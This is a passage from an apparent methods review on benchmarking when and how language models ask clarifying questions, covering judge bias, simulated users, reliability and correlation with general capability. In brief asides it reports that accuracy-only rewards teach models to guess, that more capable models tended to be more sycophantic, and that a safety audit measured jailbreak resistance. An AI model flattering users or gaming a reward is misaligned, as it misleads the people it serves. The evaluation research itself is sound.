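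The excess questions still helped on software repair. GPT-5.2 solved 69% of the incomplete tasks at least once in three attempts without a user to ask and 91% with one. Gemini 3 Flash never asked, so having a user available made almost no difference. The published results don't include how often each model asks on the original, complete tasks, so we can't tell how much of the contrast comes from different thresholds for asking and how much from GPT-5.2 being worse at recognizing when it has enough information.

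The ranking of models by how often they ask may be more stable than the rates themselves. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reused some of the office tasks and found that GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. In the original study, these models asked in 87%, 79% and 32% of attempts on office tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate differed by 56 points between the two studies, which is more than most of the differences between models.

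The software around a model can also affect how often it asks. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran five models in each of four harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools and pass information to it. In one harness, NullClaw, the models asked for clarification in 26.6% of runs on incomplete tasks, compared with averages of 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three. Clarification rates varied more across harnesses (a standard deviation of 7.4 points) than across models (3.9 points), although NullClaw accounts for most of the variation between harnesses.

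Post-training can also raise or lower a threshold. If training rewards only correct final answers, a model that asks a question and stops there gets nothing, while one that guesses with a 10% chance of being right gets a tenth of the reward on average. This would teach the model to guess even when it can tell that something is missing. Sadi and colleagues note that the guessing they observed is what one would expect from evaluations that count only accuracy, though they didn't test the cause.

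Results from Dong and colleagues suggest that general capability is more closely related to discrimination than to the threshold. They asked 44 open models whether a tool would help in a given situation, such as a humidifier in a very dry room. Within a family, larger models generally discriminated better, but the relationship between size and threshold varied across families. Two releases of Mistral Small, both with 24 billion parameters, had thresholds on opposite sides of neutral.

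Besides these questions about using tools, Dong and colleagues asked models whether they had enough information to solve QuestBench problems. Across 18 models, discrimination on the two tests correlated at 0.69, while the thresholds correlated at −0.02. A model with a high threshold for approving a tool may therefore have a low threshold for answering that it has enough information. Some apparent thresholds are also just preferences for one word. When the researchers reversed the tool question so that "no" meant using the tool, three Qwen3.5 models and GLM-4-32B still mostly answered "no".

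### The case for counting readiness as skill

Being good at asking questions means knowing when to ask as well as asking good questions. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) describes when to ask and how to ask as two coupled skills. *CLAIM* (2026) counts reliably deciding when clarification is needed as part of the core challenge.

The strongest reason to agree is that discrimination is an ability. A model can't tell that a request is incomplete without working out what the answer depends on, which is also the first step towards a good question. But the weak correlation in QuestBench between detecting a gap and identifying the missing fact suggests that a model can be good at one and not the other. Discrimination also doesn't seem to be just general knowledge. In the 15 models for which Dong and colleagues had scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, discrimination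 on tool questions correlated with discrimination on QuestBench at 0.75. The correlation fell to 0.55 after they controlled for MMLU scores. With so few models, that is only borderline evidence of a more specific ability.

Whether the threshold counts as part of the skill depends on why it moves. A fixed tendency to ask more or less is closer to a setting, since a sentence in the prompt can change it, and Dong and colleagues also shifted it by training without a significant change in discrimination. Choosing the right threshold for the situation takes judgement about how bad a mistake would be and how much a question would bother the user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed some of this judgement, asking 0.99 questions per attempt when the missing information was essential and the user was waiting, but only 0.22 when it could infer the information and the user was busy.

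Asking more questions doesn't replace good judgement about whether to ask. *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that as a model asks more questions, its performance on software tasks often levels off or declines, while the burden on the user grows. A test that credits every question on an incomplete task wouldn't show this. *AgentAbstain* (2026) pairs tasks on which a model should ask with similar ones on which it should act, so a model that always asks fails one task in each pair.

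## How judges, simulated users and scoring rules affect the correlation

A test's design can change the measured correlation between question-asking and general capability even when the models ask no better or worse than before. For example, if a judge model gave an extra point for elegant wording, the correlation would rise because strong models write more elegantly, even though no question had become more useful. Other design features lower the correlation, mostly by adding noise or by leaving too little difference between the models' scores.

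### Judge models

Free-form questions have no answer key, so researchers often use a language model to grade them. *ClarifyMT-Bench* compared GPT-4.1's grades for clarifying questions with human grades on the same scale and found a correlation of 0.658. That is moderately strong, but the two sets of grades share only about 43% of their variance.

GPT-4.1 was also one of the ten models tested, and it wrote some of the ambiguous requests. DeepSeek-V3 wrote some too but received some of the lowest grades, so writing the requests doesn't seem to have helped it much.

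Some judges reward form over substance. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), a judge model gave high marks to responses that fitted the format and topic but had little content. Such a judge might score "Could you tell me a little more about the dimensions of your room?" above "How high are the walls?", although the shorter question is more likely to get the missing number. This bias would usually raise the correlation between question-asking scores and capability, because strong models are better at polished wording.

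Length can have a similar effect. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from doctors and interview simulated patients in 200 scenarios. All eight then ranked the results without knowing which model had produced them. A response twice as long ranked 1.3 places higher among the written answers and 1.7 to 3.0 places higher among the interviews. Longer responses may also have been more thorough, so this may not all be bias.

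To detect self-preference, Ansari and colleagues compared each judge's ranking of its own model's text with the other seven judges' rankings of the same text. All eight judges ranked their own model higher than the others did, by an average of 1.22 places for written answers and 0.53 to 0.62 places for interviews. Based on the published figures, GPT-5.6 Sol gave its own full-length interviews an average rank of 2.6, while the other judges gave them about 3.8.

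A judge model that scores its own outputs too highly raises the correlation if it is a strong model and lowers it if it is a weak one. Researchers mostly use strong models as judges, so this bias will more often raise the correlation. The bias also extends to other models that resemble the judge. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found an average correlation of 0.84 between a judge's scores and how similar the graded models were to it. Some of that relationship remained after controlling for accuracy.

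Not every judge favours its own output. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 models and found that eight favoured their own output, nine marked it down and three showed no measurable bias either way. The result can also depend on whether judges give marks or rankings. In Ansari and colleagues' study, GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own written answers lower marks than the other judges did but ranked them above 94% of the competing answers, so it probably marks everything harshly.

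### Models that write their own test

Models can also gain an advantage by writing the test items. In *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval*, Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown (2025) had six models set each other puzzles about what a short program would output. They kept only the puzzles that the model setting them could answer more than 55% of the time. Relative to their rivals, four of the six models did best on their own puzzles, and a fifth came close. The sixth, Claude Haiku 3.5, had no puzzles left after this filter.

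The filter causes part of this pattern because it keeps only puzzles that their author answered well, whether or not the rivals did. But a model's advantage on its own items is still a problem for any test that pools items written by the tested models. If strong models contribute more of the usable items, the correlation with capability rises. Scoring each model only on items that others wrote would remove the effect.

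Gould and colleagues also scored how well models set puzzles, based on how often rival models failed to solve them. By this measure, Claude Haiku 3.5 was better at setting puzzles than at answering them, although it couldn't reliably answer its own. Marro and colleagues' mathematics contest avoided this problem by counting a question only if the model that wrote it could answer it, but this rule makes the question-setting score depend partly on answering ability.

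### Simulated users

A weak simulated user can lower a strong model's score. Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, tested GPT-5.4 on ambiguous requests with two models playing the user. It got 63% right when GPT-5 was the user but only 45% when the user was Phi-4, a much weaker model, which invented information in 11% of cases. The researchers then restricted the user to a short list of facts about what it wanted and one stock reply, "Please proceed with your best judgment." With this restriction, GPT-5.4 scored about 62% with either model as the user. The size of the original gap is uncertain because results with the unrestricted Phi-4 varied a lot between runs.

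If every model faces the same unreliable answerer, the added noise usually lowers the correlation. When each model answers its own questions, weak models get weak answerers, which should raise the correlation. But self-answering can also lower it. In Potash's Wikipedia game, Claude Opus 5 came last mainly because the copy of it that answered its questions gave wrong answers.

Answerers can also be too helpful. Suppose a model asks the vague question "How big is the room?" and the user replies with the length, the width, the wall height and the number of coats. The model learns as much as it would from several good questions. This hides differences in question-asking skill, so the final score depends more on how well models use what they are told.

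*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 real people on 165 customer-service tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative and tended to give all their information at the start, and the model serving them succeeded more often than it did with people. But on similar tasks, *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that testing with simulated users overestimated success on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones. Success rates differed by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the user.

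Some answerers are explicitly allowed to say more than they need to. In the city-guessing game, Pedrozo and colleagues told the answerer to "provide minimal helpful information" if it couldn't answer yes or no. A player could therefore gain by breaking the rules and asking a question that didn't have a yes-or-no answer.

Other errors occur when the simulated user misunderstands the question. In the medical tasks that Huang and colleagues built from decision trees, a model answers each free-form question by matching it to a list of findings. A manual check of 200 replies found that 91% were correct for GPT-5's questions and 85% for Qwen3-30B's. The most common mistake was to answer a related question instead, such as how long hair loss had lasted when the question was about its type. This gives the questioning model a fact it didn't ask for. If this happens more often with weaker models, it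 narrows the gap between weak and strong models, but the difference between 91% and 85% could be due to chance.

A strict answerer makes the opposite mistake by withholding information from models that ask useful questions. In *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026), GPT-4o gives the user's reply only if the model's question means the same as a reference question, and otherwise returns "irrelevant". If the reference question for the paint problem were about the number of coats, a model that asked about wall height would learn nothing. Models whose questions resemble the reference questions would therefore have an advantage.

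The effect of these errors varies widely between tests. Reviewers of *τ²-Bench* (2025), another customer-service test, found mistakes by the simulated user in 40% of retail conversations and 47% of airline ones. In 12–13% of conversations, the mistake made the task impossible to complete. In the rule-guessing game of *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026), the answerer's mistakes had almost no effect on whether players won.

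*AFFORDANCE20Q* (2026) tested the effect of the answerer by replacing Qwen3-14B with GPT-5 in a guessing game about objects, and success rates changed by at most 2.6 points. The paper reports that the ranking stayed the same, but GPT-5-mini overtook Qwen3.5-9B in the basic version of the game. Both Qwen players and both GPT players did slightly better with the answerer from their own model family. Each of these differences is small enough to be due to chance.

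### Subject knowledge

Knowing about a disease or a city helps a model ask useful questions, interpret the replies or guess without asking. Ordinary benchmarks test the same knowledge, which raises the correlation between their scores and scores for question-asking.

Dutta and colleagues' results show how much this can matter. They tested four models on trivia questions with several readings and on ambiguous requests for information from a database. If a model assumed the wrong reading, the simulated user corrected it. A conversation is "clean" if the model makes no wrong assumptions and asks no repeated or irrelevant questions.

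| Model | Trivia, correct | Trivia, clean | Database, correct | Database, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 34.3% | 21.5% | 44.6% | 34.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 30.8% | 23.4% | 45.2% | 36.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.1% | 30.5% | 53.5% | 37.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.5% | 31.8% | 66.2% | 36.0% |

On trivia, the two stronger models got about twice as many answers right, which Dutta and colleagues attribute to their greater knowledge. On the database requests, the four models had almost the same share of clean conversations, but their accuracy differed by up to 22 points. A correlation based on accuracy would mostly reflect what the models knew and how well they could write database queries. The clean rate isn't a pure measure of asking either, because the models rarely asked anything in these runs and usually kept a conversation clean by guessing the intended reading.

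One way to detect whether knowledge affects the scores is to give every model the relevant knowledge, as Huang and colleagues did with their medical decision trees, and see whether the ranking changes. A hospital choosing a model would want knowledge to count toward the score, but someone looking for a separate asking skill would not.

### Instructions, formats and turn limits

A model can fail a question-asking test because it loses track of long instructions or puts its question in the wrong format. Weak models make these errors more often, which usually raises the correlation. The clearest case is Gemma 2 2B, which went from almost no right answers on QuestBench's logic problems to about GPT-4o's level once it had seen worked examples. Counting unusable replies separately from bad questions or rerunning the test with simpler instructions would reveal the problem.

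Multiple-choice formats add noise even for strong models. Gould and colleagues found that the order of the options and which wrong options were included both strongly affected whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered correctly. They therefore reshuffled the options and repeated each puzzle until the estimated score was stable.

The number of turns can change how models rank. Ansari and colleagues had judges rank the same patient interviews after two, four, six and eight messages. Qwen 3.5 122B ranked first of the eight models after two messages and last after eight. A benchmark that allowed one question would have put it ahead of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Rules about what a model can do in each turn also affect results. In Huang and colleagues' simpler equation problems, allowing only one question per turn often led models to stop early and guess.

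### Exposure in training

Models may have seen public test items during training. Dutta and colleagues took their trivia questions from AmbigQA, a dataset published in 2020 that lists the possible readings of each question. A model that remembered those lists would know what to ask about without working it out. Larger models generally memorize more, so exposure would tend to raise the correlation.

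Memorizing test items could also lower the correlation, if a model remembers an answer and doesn't notice that the question has other readings. Dutta and colleagues found that models often assumed the best-known reading, such as the American version of something when the user meant the British one. That could come from memorized items or from how often each version appears in ordinary text, and the scores don't show which.

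Researchers can test for exposure by writing new items of the same kind, or changing the names and numbers in old ones, and seeing which models' scores fall. Generating a new game each time also helps, but only partly, because a model that has never seen a particular game of Twenty Questions may still have read thousands of others, including good opening questions.

### Ceilings, floors and unreliable scores

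When most models score close to 100% or close to zero, small random differences can decide their order. Suppose five models, listed from least to most capable, would solve 98%, 98.5%, 99%, 99.5% and 100% of all possible problems. On a test of 200 problems, chance typically moves the middle model's score by about 0.7 points, more than the 0.5-point gap between neighbours. The expected correlation between test score and capability is then about 0.75. If the models would instead solve 40%, 50%, 60%, 70% and 80% of all possible problems, the expected correlation would be about 0.98.

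The simpler equation problems in Huang and colleagues' study have such a ceiling. In SKATE, Gould and colleagues' ratings of five models correlated at 0.87 with scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions on which the models got 41–68%. The correlation with Humanity's Last Exam was only 0.18, but all five models scored near the floor on that exam, between 3.3% and 5.3%. Leaving out Gemini 2.0 Flash, which led by 1.3 points, would raise that correlation to 0.78.

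A floor can also inflate a correlation if only one or two models are on it, as in Battleship and number guessing.

Ceilings and floors are special cases of low reliability. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between models, and would therefore reappear if researchers ran the test again with different items or samples. It runs from 0 to 1. Charles Spearman, the psychologist for whom the rank correlation is named, worked out in 1904 how it limits a correlation:

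observed r = true r × √(reliability 1 × reliability 2)

Suppose the true correlation between asking and general capability is 0.9. If the capability score has a reliability of 0.8 and the asking score has one of 0.6, the observed correlation will be about

0.9 × √(0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 0.62.

The two abilities are nearly the same, but someone who saw only the correlation of 0.62 might conclude that asking is largely a separate skill. Question-asking tests are especially likely to mislead in this way because chance affects several parts of each conversation, including the model's choice of question, the user's reply and the judge's grade.

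Dividing an observed correlation by the square root in the formula gives an estimate of the true correlation. With few models, this estimate can exceed 1, the maximum possible correlation. For example, an observed correlation of 0.75 with the same reliabilities would give 1.08. The formula also assumes that the errors in the two scores are unrelated. If a model loses points on both tests because it handles their shared output format badly, the observed correlation can be too high instead of too low.

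### Checks on a question-asking test

Rule-based answerers remove misunderstandings, because a program works out each reply from the problem. Researchers still have to decide how helpful the program should be. In Huang and colleagues' logic problems, it picks the valid reply that reveals the least, and models do worse than with a more cooperative version. When the researchers tried two other ways of choosing replies on the gene problems, the scores changed, but all four models they tested still did much worse when more facts were missing. Such programs also need a fixed list of possible questions, so they can't test how well a model words its own. Dutta and colleagues compromise with a restricted user, a model that interprets the question but can reply only with listed facts.

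A panel of judges from different model families is better than a single judge, and no model should grade itself. Researchers can also calculate the correlation with capability separately for each judge. If the correlation varies a lot between judges, it depends partly on the choice of judge.

Human audits show whether the judges and simulated users are right, but many are small. *AppWorld-UL* (2026) found only 4 errors in 312 replies from its simulated user. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), the judge agreed with people on 41 of the 57 pairs of conversations in which they had a preference. *A Tri-Agent Framework for Evaluating and Aligning Question Clarification Capabilities* (Zhao, Pandey and Misra, 2025) reports a correlation of 0.87 between its judge and a human, but this covers one criterion and 50 dialogues, and the human was one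 of the authors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet played the asker, the user and the judge in that study. An audit should include replies to every tested model, because errors that favour some models distort the correlation more than errors that affect all models equally.

Repeated runs provide the reliability figures for Spearman's formula, but repeating a test with the same judge doesn't reveal that judge's biases. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) had two judge models grade 300 responses three times each. Both judges were highly consistent, but they agreed much less with nine human raters and graded too generously. Repeated runs should therefore also vary the items, the answerer and the judge.

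Researchers need to test subject knowledge separately, on the same items. Before a medical conversation, for instance, they could ask each model what it means when a finger catches as it bends. They could then compare how well models ask questions when they know the same amount about the case.

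## Accounting for general capability across a small set of models

Even a question-asking test with perfect judges and simulated users would probably correlate with general capability, because nearly every benchmark does. To learn anything about question-asking in particular, researchers have to estimate how much of the correlation any benchmark would have shown. They often have fewer than 20 models, so the estimate is very uncertain.

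### Why most benchmark scores rise together

A larger model, trained on more text with more computing power, is usually better at mathematics, coding and reading alike. *Safetywashing* reports a rank correlation of 0.965 between training compute and general capability across base models, which have had no post-training. Developers also train on much of the same internet text and work to improve their scores on the same well-known benchmarks.

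Newer models are usually trained with more compute and better methods, so release date can act as a common cause of question-asking skill and general capability. In the same way, shoe size correlates with vocabulary among schoolchildren because both increase with age.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, estimated how much of the agreement between benchmarks comes from release dates. On each of five benchmarks, a straight-line trend over time accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variance in scores. Krakauer then removed this trend by comparing each model's score with the score expected for its date. Across the 19 models with results on all five benchmarks, the average correlation between benchmarks fell only from 0.82 to 0.71, so a model that was good for its date on one benchmark was usually good for its date on the others.

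Researchers could make the same adjustment to question-asking scores. If asking and general capability are correlated only because both improved over the same years, the adjustment should remove most of the correlation. It doesn't do so for ordinary benchmarks, perhaps because models released in the same month can differ greatly in size.

### A general factor in 591 models

In people, scores on different mental tests also tend to correlate, which led Spearman to propose a general intelligence factor, g, in 1904. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, looked for a similar factor in language models. They downloaded results for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Many were near copies of each other, so the researchers removed models with almost identical scores, and then models with similar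 names and the same number of parameters, which left 591.

The 12 tests covered reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge. Scores on every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 for mental tests in people. A single general factor, which gives each model one number, accounted for 66% of the variance in the models' scores.

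Part of the contrast with people comes from test length, since longer tests give more reliable scores. The average correlation among the six shortest tests was 0.63. The general factor also correlated at 0.54 with parameter count, and most of the gain came below about 10 billion parameters.

Ilić and Gignac expected four narrower abilities beneath the general factor, but that structure didn't fit the data. Only reading and specialist knowledge formed a separate group. None of the 12 tests let a model ask a question, so the study can't show whether question-asking would have formed another group.

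A general factor can also reflect many abilities rather than one. Krakauer describes the psychologist Godfrey Thomson's 1916 proposal that each test draws on many small abilities, some of which it shares with other tests. Suppose there are 100 unrelated small abilities and each test depends equally on a random half of them. Any two tests then share about 25 abilities and correlate at about 0.5, although no ability contributes to every test. Question-asking and algebra might correlate because both require keeping track of what depends on what, even if they differ in most other respects.

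Researchers also disagree about whether the factor in language models is intelligence or accumulated achievement. A student who has learned the whole syllabus can do well in every exam and still be poor at unfamiliar problems. Gignac and Szodorai argued earlier that an intelligence test has to be new to whoever takes it, and that language models, given how developers train them, may show achievement more than intelligence. But developers know that they shouldn't train on benchmark questions, so high scores may partly reflect an ability to handle new ones. Ilić and Gignac leave the question open and call the factor "artificial general ability".

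Correlations can't show whether the general factor is mostly reasoning or mostly achievement, because both explanations predict that scores will rise together. If the factor is mostly reasoning, its correlation with question-asking suggests that good questions come from good reasoning. If it is mostly achievement, the correlation could instead come from training data that contains both more mathematics and more examples of people asking good questions.

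The number of factors depends on which models and benchmarks researchers include. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) found an average correlation of 0.56 and three factors, which roughly corresponded to reasoning, comprehension and predicting the next word. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on 10 benchmarks and found one factor that accounted for 75% of the variance.

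Krakauer suggests that the general factor has weakened since reasoning models appeared. On four benchmarks, the first principal component accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models released from September 2024 on. This is very weak evidence, because four unrelated benchmarks would also give a first component of roughly 60% with only four models. Krakauer acknowledges that the sample is too small to confirm the change.

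### Eighteen abilities instead of one

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) describe each model by 18 scores in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, published in *Nature*. They wrote rubrics for 18 kinds of demand that a question can make, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of natural science. GPT-4o then used each rubric to rate 16,108 benchmark questions from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more.

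A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions whose demand on every other scale is no higher. For example, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 4.5 for quantitative reasoning and 4.3 for logical reasoning. A typical question from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, has demands of 2 and 1 on those scales, and the model got 90.5% of the benchmark right. It got 13.3% right on a hard set of olympiad problems with demands around 4 and 5.

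Across the 15 models tested, knowledge scores depended mostly on size, while reasoning scores were higher in models that use chain-of-thought reasoning. Two models with the same overall score could therefore have different strengths, and a comparison of question-asking across models might reflect either knowledge or reasoning.

Two of the scales cover skills close to parts of question-asking. One rates how much a task requires identifying relevant information, and the other how much it requires recognizing the limits of one's own knowledge. In the paper's 2025 preprint, models with chain-of-thought kept succeeding on questions that rated high on the first scale, while other models plateaued around level 4. But the questions come from ordinary benchmarks, and according to the preprint, few involve interaction. A model that can pick the relevant facts out of a long question may still not ask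 for one that is missing.

Zhou and colleagues object to factor analysis because its results depend on the whole set of models. They calculate each model's ability scores from that model's results alone, so adding a new model can change a general factor but not another model's score for logical reasoning. The ability scores still depend on the rubrics and on which questions the battery includes.

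Scoring models on 18 separate abilities is compatible with giving them one overall score. The 18 scores can correlate strongly across models, and when they do, a single score can rank most models correctly. For question-asking, the main advantage of separate scores is that researchers could check which ability correlates with better questions.

### Measuring how much a new benchmark overlaps with capability

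The method in *Safetywashing* needs only benchmark scores. The researchers put these in a table with a row for each model and a column for each of 12 capability benchmarks, then rescaled each column to the same average and spread so that a benchmark with widely varying scores wouldn't dominate.

They then calculated the first principal component, which weights the benchmarks so that the weighted total varies as much as possible between models. That total is the model's capability score. When the benchmarks correlate about equally with each other, the weights are similar and the score is close to a plain average of the rescaled results. The component accounted for 71% of the variance among 26 chat models and 78% among 27 base models.

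Finally, they calculated the Spearman correlation between the capability scores and scores on the safety benchmark they wanted to examine. To do this for question-asking, one would replace the safety benchmark with the asking test, run the test on the same models and leave it out of the capability score.

The capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 0.675 on average, and the paper counts correlations below 0.4 as low. TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, correlated with the capability score at 0.81, so it ranked models much as a test of general capability would. Scores for avoiding sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, correlated with the capability score at −0.67, so more capable models tended to be more sycophantic.

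If scores on the new benchmark correlate highly with general capability, a better score is weak evidence of progress on anything specific, since a developer could probably raise the score by training a bigger model. A high correlation doesn't show that the two tests measure the same ability, or that one ability causes the other. At a correlation of 0.8, capability accounts for 64% of the variance in the ranks. The other 36% could be noise, a separate skill or both.

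A test of question-asking can still be useful when its scores closely track general capability. A hospital, for example, needs to know how often a model fails to ask about a fever, even if a general score would have predicted which model fails least.

The paper goes too far in interpreting a low correlation as a sign that a benchmark measures something distinct from general capability. A test scored by coin flips would also have a correlation near zero, so low correlations are only informative once researchers have shown that the scores are reliable.

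The way researchers score a skill can also determine how strongly it correlates with general capability. The paper compares two measures of calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Across chat models, the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 0.955, but root mean square calibration error correlated at only 0.201. The Brier score improves when a model gets more answers right, so across models it mostly reflects accuracy. Final accuracy on a question-asking test has the same problem, because it also rises when a model is better at answering.

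### Removing capability from a correlation

Suppose that models with higher question-asking scores also complete more tasks for users. That could be because good questions help, or because stronger models are better at both. Partial correlation estimates how closely asking and task success are related among models of equal capability. If x is asking, y is task success and z is capability, the formula is

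r(xy, controlling for z) = (r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)).

Suppose asking and task success correlate at 0.6, asking and capability at 0.8, and task success and capability at 0.7. If asking and task success were related only through capability, they would correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, which is 0.04 below the actual figure. Dividing that difference by √(0.36 × 0.51) ≈ 0.43 gives a partial correlation of about 0.09, so almost all of the original relationship disappears after controlling for capability.

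The same figure comes from predicting each model's asking score and task success from its capability, subtracting the predictions from the actual values, and correlating the remainders. If a model scores 70% on asking and its capability predicts 60%, its remainder is +10 points. The correlation measures whether models that ask better than expected from their capability also tend to complete more tasks than expected.

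The capability score shouldn't include the tests being compared. Krakauer removed the first principal component of five benchmarks from those same benchmarks and found that the remainders correlated at −0.24 on average. The component weighted the five benchmarks about equally, and removing such a component forces the average correlation to be close to −1/4 whatever the models are like. Each model's remainders have to add up to roughly zero, so if some are positive, others must be negative. The −0.24 therefore isn't evidence that models trade one ability for another.

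### Removing too little or too much

Partial correlation removes only what the capability score measures. Suppose asking and task success are related entirely through general capability, with true correlations with capability of 0.8 and 0.7 as before, and so correlate with each other at 0.56. With a perfect capability score, the partial correlation would be zero. If the score has a reliability of 0.8, it correlates with the other two at only about 0.72 and 0.63, and the partial correlation is 0.21. Researchers might mistake that for a separate asking skill, although it comes entirely from noise in the capability score.

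A reliable capability score can cause the same problem if it leaves out part of general ability. For example, asking good questions over several turns and completing a long task both require planning. If the capability score comes only from exam questions, differences in planning remain after controlling for it, and they make question-asking and task success look related beyond what general ability explains.

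Dong and colleagues found a partial correlation of 0.55 between their two discrimination tests, but they controlled only for MMLU, so general reasoning could account for some or all of the correlation.

Controlling for capability can also remove real differences in question-asking skill. Suppose one model works out that the amount of paint depends on wall height and asks for the height, while another doesn't and asks about colour. The first model's better reasoning raises both its capability score and the quality of its questions. If all differences in question quality arise this way, controlling for capability leaves no difference in question quality, even though the first model's question helps its user buy the right amount of paint.

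A partial correlation near zero can't show whether asking good questions draws on general reasoning or whether the scoring merely rewards it. To find out, researchers have to look at the questions themselves or change the scoring.

The ordinary correlation is enough for someone choosing between models who wants to know whether the stronger one will ask better questions. A researcher who wants to know whether a question-asking test adds information beyond a general capability score needs the partial correlation.

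### How uncertain a correlation is with few models

Many of the question-asking studies above tested between six and 15 models. The usual way to calculate a 95% interval for a correlation is to convert it with z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), add and subtract 1.96 / √(n − 3), where n is the number of models, and convert the two results back. For an observed correlation of 0.7, this gives:

| Number of models | 95% interval |
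|---|---|
| 5 | −0.48 to 0.98 |
| 8 | −0.01 to 0.94 |
| 18 | 0.35 to 0.88 |
| 50 | 0.52 to 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.58 to 0.79 |

If a study finds a correlation of 0.7 across five models, the true correlation could still be moderately negative. With 18 models, it is probably positive, but it could be well below or well above the usual correlation between two benchmarks.

Partial correlations are slightly more uncertain, because the formula uses n − 4. If the earlier partial correlation of 0.09 came from 18 models, its interval would run from −0.41 to 0.55.

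Huang and colleagues' results show how misleading a correlation that controls for general capability can be when it covers only a few models. Across the six of their models with scores on Epoch AI's index, the rank correlation between obtaining enough information in logic and obtaining enough in gene networks is 0.03. Controlling for the index raises it to 0.53, with an interval of about −0.66 to 0.96. The result could easily be chance, so it is weak evidence of an information-seeking skill that general capability had hidden.

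The correlation also depends on the range of models tested. Suppose asking and capability correlate at 0.7 across models of every size. If researchers test only leading models, whose capability scores vary half as much, the expected correlation drops to 0.44, even though the relationship between capability and asking is the same. Adding a few very weak models raises the correlation. Two studies can therefore report quite different correlations just because they tested different models.

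The intervals in the table also assume that the models are independent, which they often aren't. Models from one developer usually share training data and methods, and may share habits such as readily asking for clarification. If 18 models were six groups of three near copies, they would provide little more information than six models, and the interval for a correlation of 0.7 would be closer to the one for six independent models (−0.26 to 0.96) than to the one for 18 (0.35 to 0.88).

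Including near copies of the same model may barely change the correlation. Ilić and Gignac got very similar results from samples of 591, 1,599 and 2,415 models. The main danger is that near copies enlarge the sample and so make the result look more precise than it is.

### An audit where the correlations changed

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, July 2026), an audit of agent-safety benchmarks, shows how much these problems can matter in practice. It ran four safety benchmarks on up to 22 models from nine developers. The audit compared models in the same way but didn't test question-asking, so its correlations don't apply to asking.

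One of the benchmarks, R-Judge, has a model read records of what an AI agent did and label each one safe or unsafe. Another, AgentHarm, gives an agent harmful tasks and measures how much of them it carries out. Across 18 models, the rank correlation between recognizing safe records on R-Judge and avoiding harm on AgentHarm was 0.02. Across the first seven models, it had been −0.64, which looked like a trade-off between the two kinds of safety.

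A correlation of −0.64 across seven models has a 95% confidence interval of −0.94 to 0.22, which is wide enough that it should have prompted caution. When Wang and colleagues drew random sets of seven from the 18 models, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Leaving out all of one developer's models also changed the correlation for the full set, to between −0.22 and 0.39 depending on the developer.

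Another correlation, between recognizing safe records and MMLU scores, fell from 0.85 with nine models to 0.16 with 20. The standard 95% confidence interval for 0.85 with nine models is 0.43 to 0.97, which doesn't include 0.16. The first nine models may have been unrepresentative, or the interval may have been too narrow because it treated similar models from the same developers as independent. Either way, calculating the interval wouldn't have shown that the correlation could fall so low.

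The scoring rule also mattered. R-Judge's main score is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are right. About 53% of the records are unsafe, so a program that always answers "unsafe" catches every unsafe record and is right about 53% of the time. Its F1 is 0.690, higher than that of five of the 21 real models, although all five could tell safe and unsafe records apart to some extent.

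A question-asking test could have the same flaw. If half the requests are incomplete and the score is F1, a model that always asks gets 0.667 without reading them. F1 on R-Judge correlated with MMLU at 0.76, while the share of safe records that a model recognized as safe correlated at 0.16. Whether the benchmark seemed to measure general capability depended on which score was used.

Wang and colleagues also calculated partial rank correlations, controlling for scores on MMLU and the science test GPQA. AgentHarm scores still correlated at 0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Both tests measure whether a model goes along with harmful requests, so this is good evidence that they measure something in common beyond exam performance.

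To allow for models from the same developer being related, the researchers repeatedly drew developers at random, included all of each one's models, and calculated an interval of 0.17 to 0.97. The ordinary formula, which treats the 19 models as independent, would give about 0.38 to 0.89.

None of the three safety scores available for most models had a clear relationship with success on customer-service tasks after controlling for MMLU and GPQA. The strongest partial correlation was −0.23. The audit could have missed a relationship, because with 18 models it had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it was about 0.62 or larger. A study would need about 86 independent models to have the same chance of detecting a partial correlation of 0.3 between question-asking and task success.

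## What changes when models are trained or prompted to ask better questions

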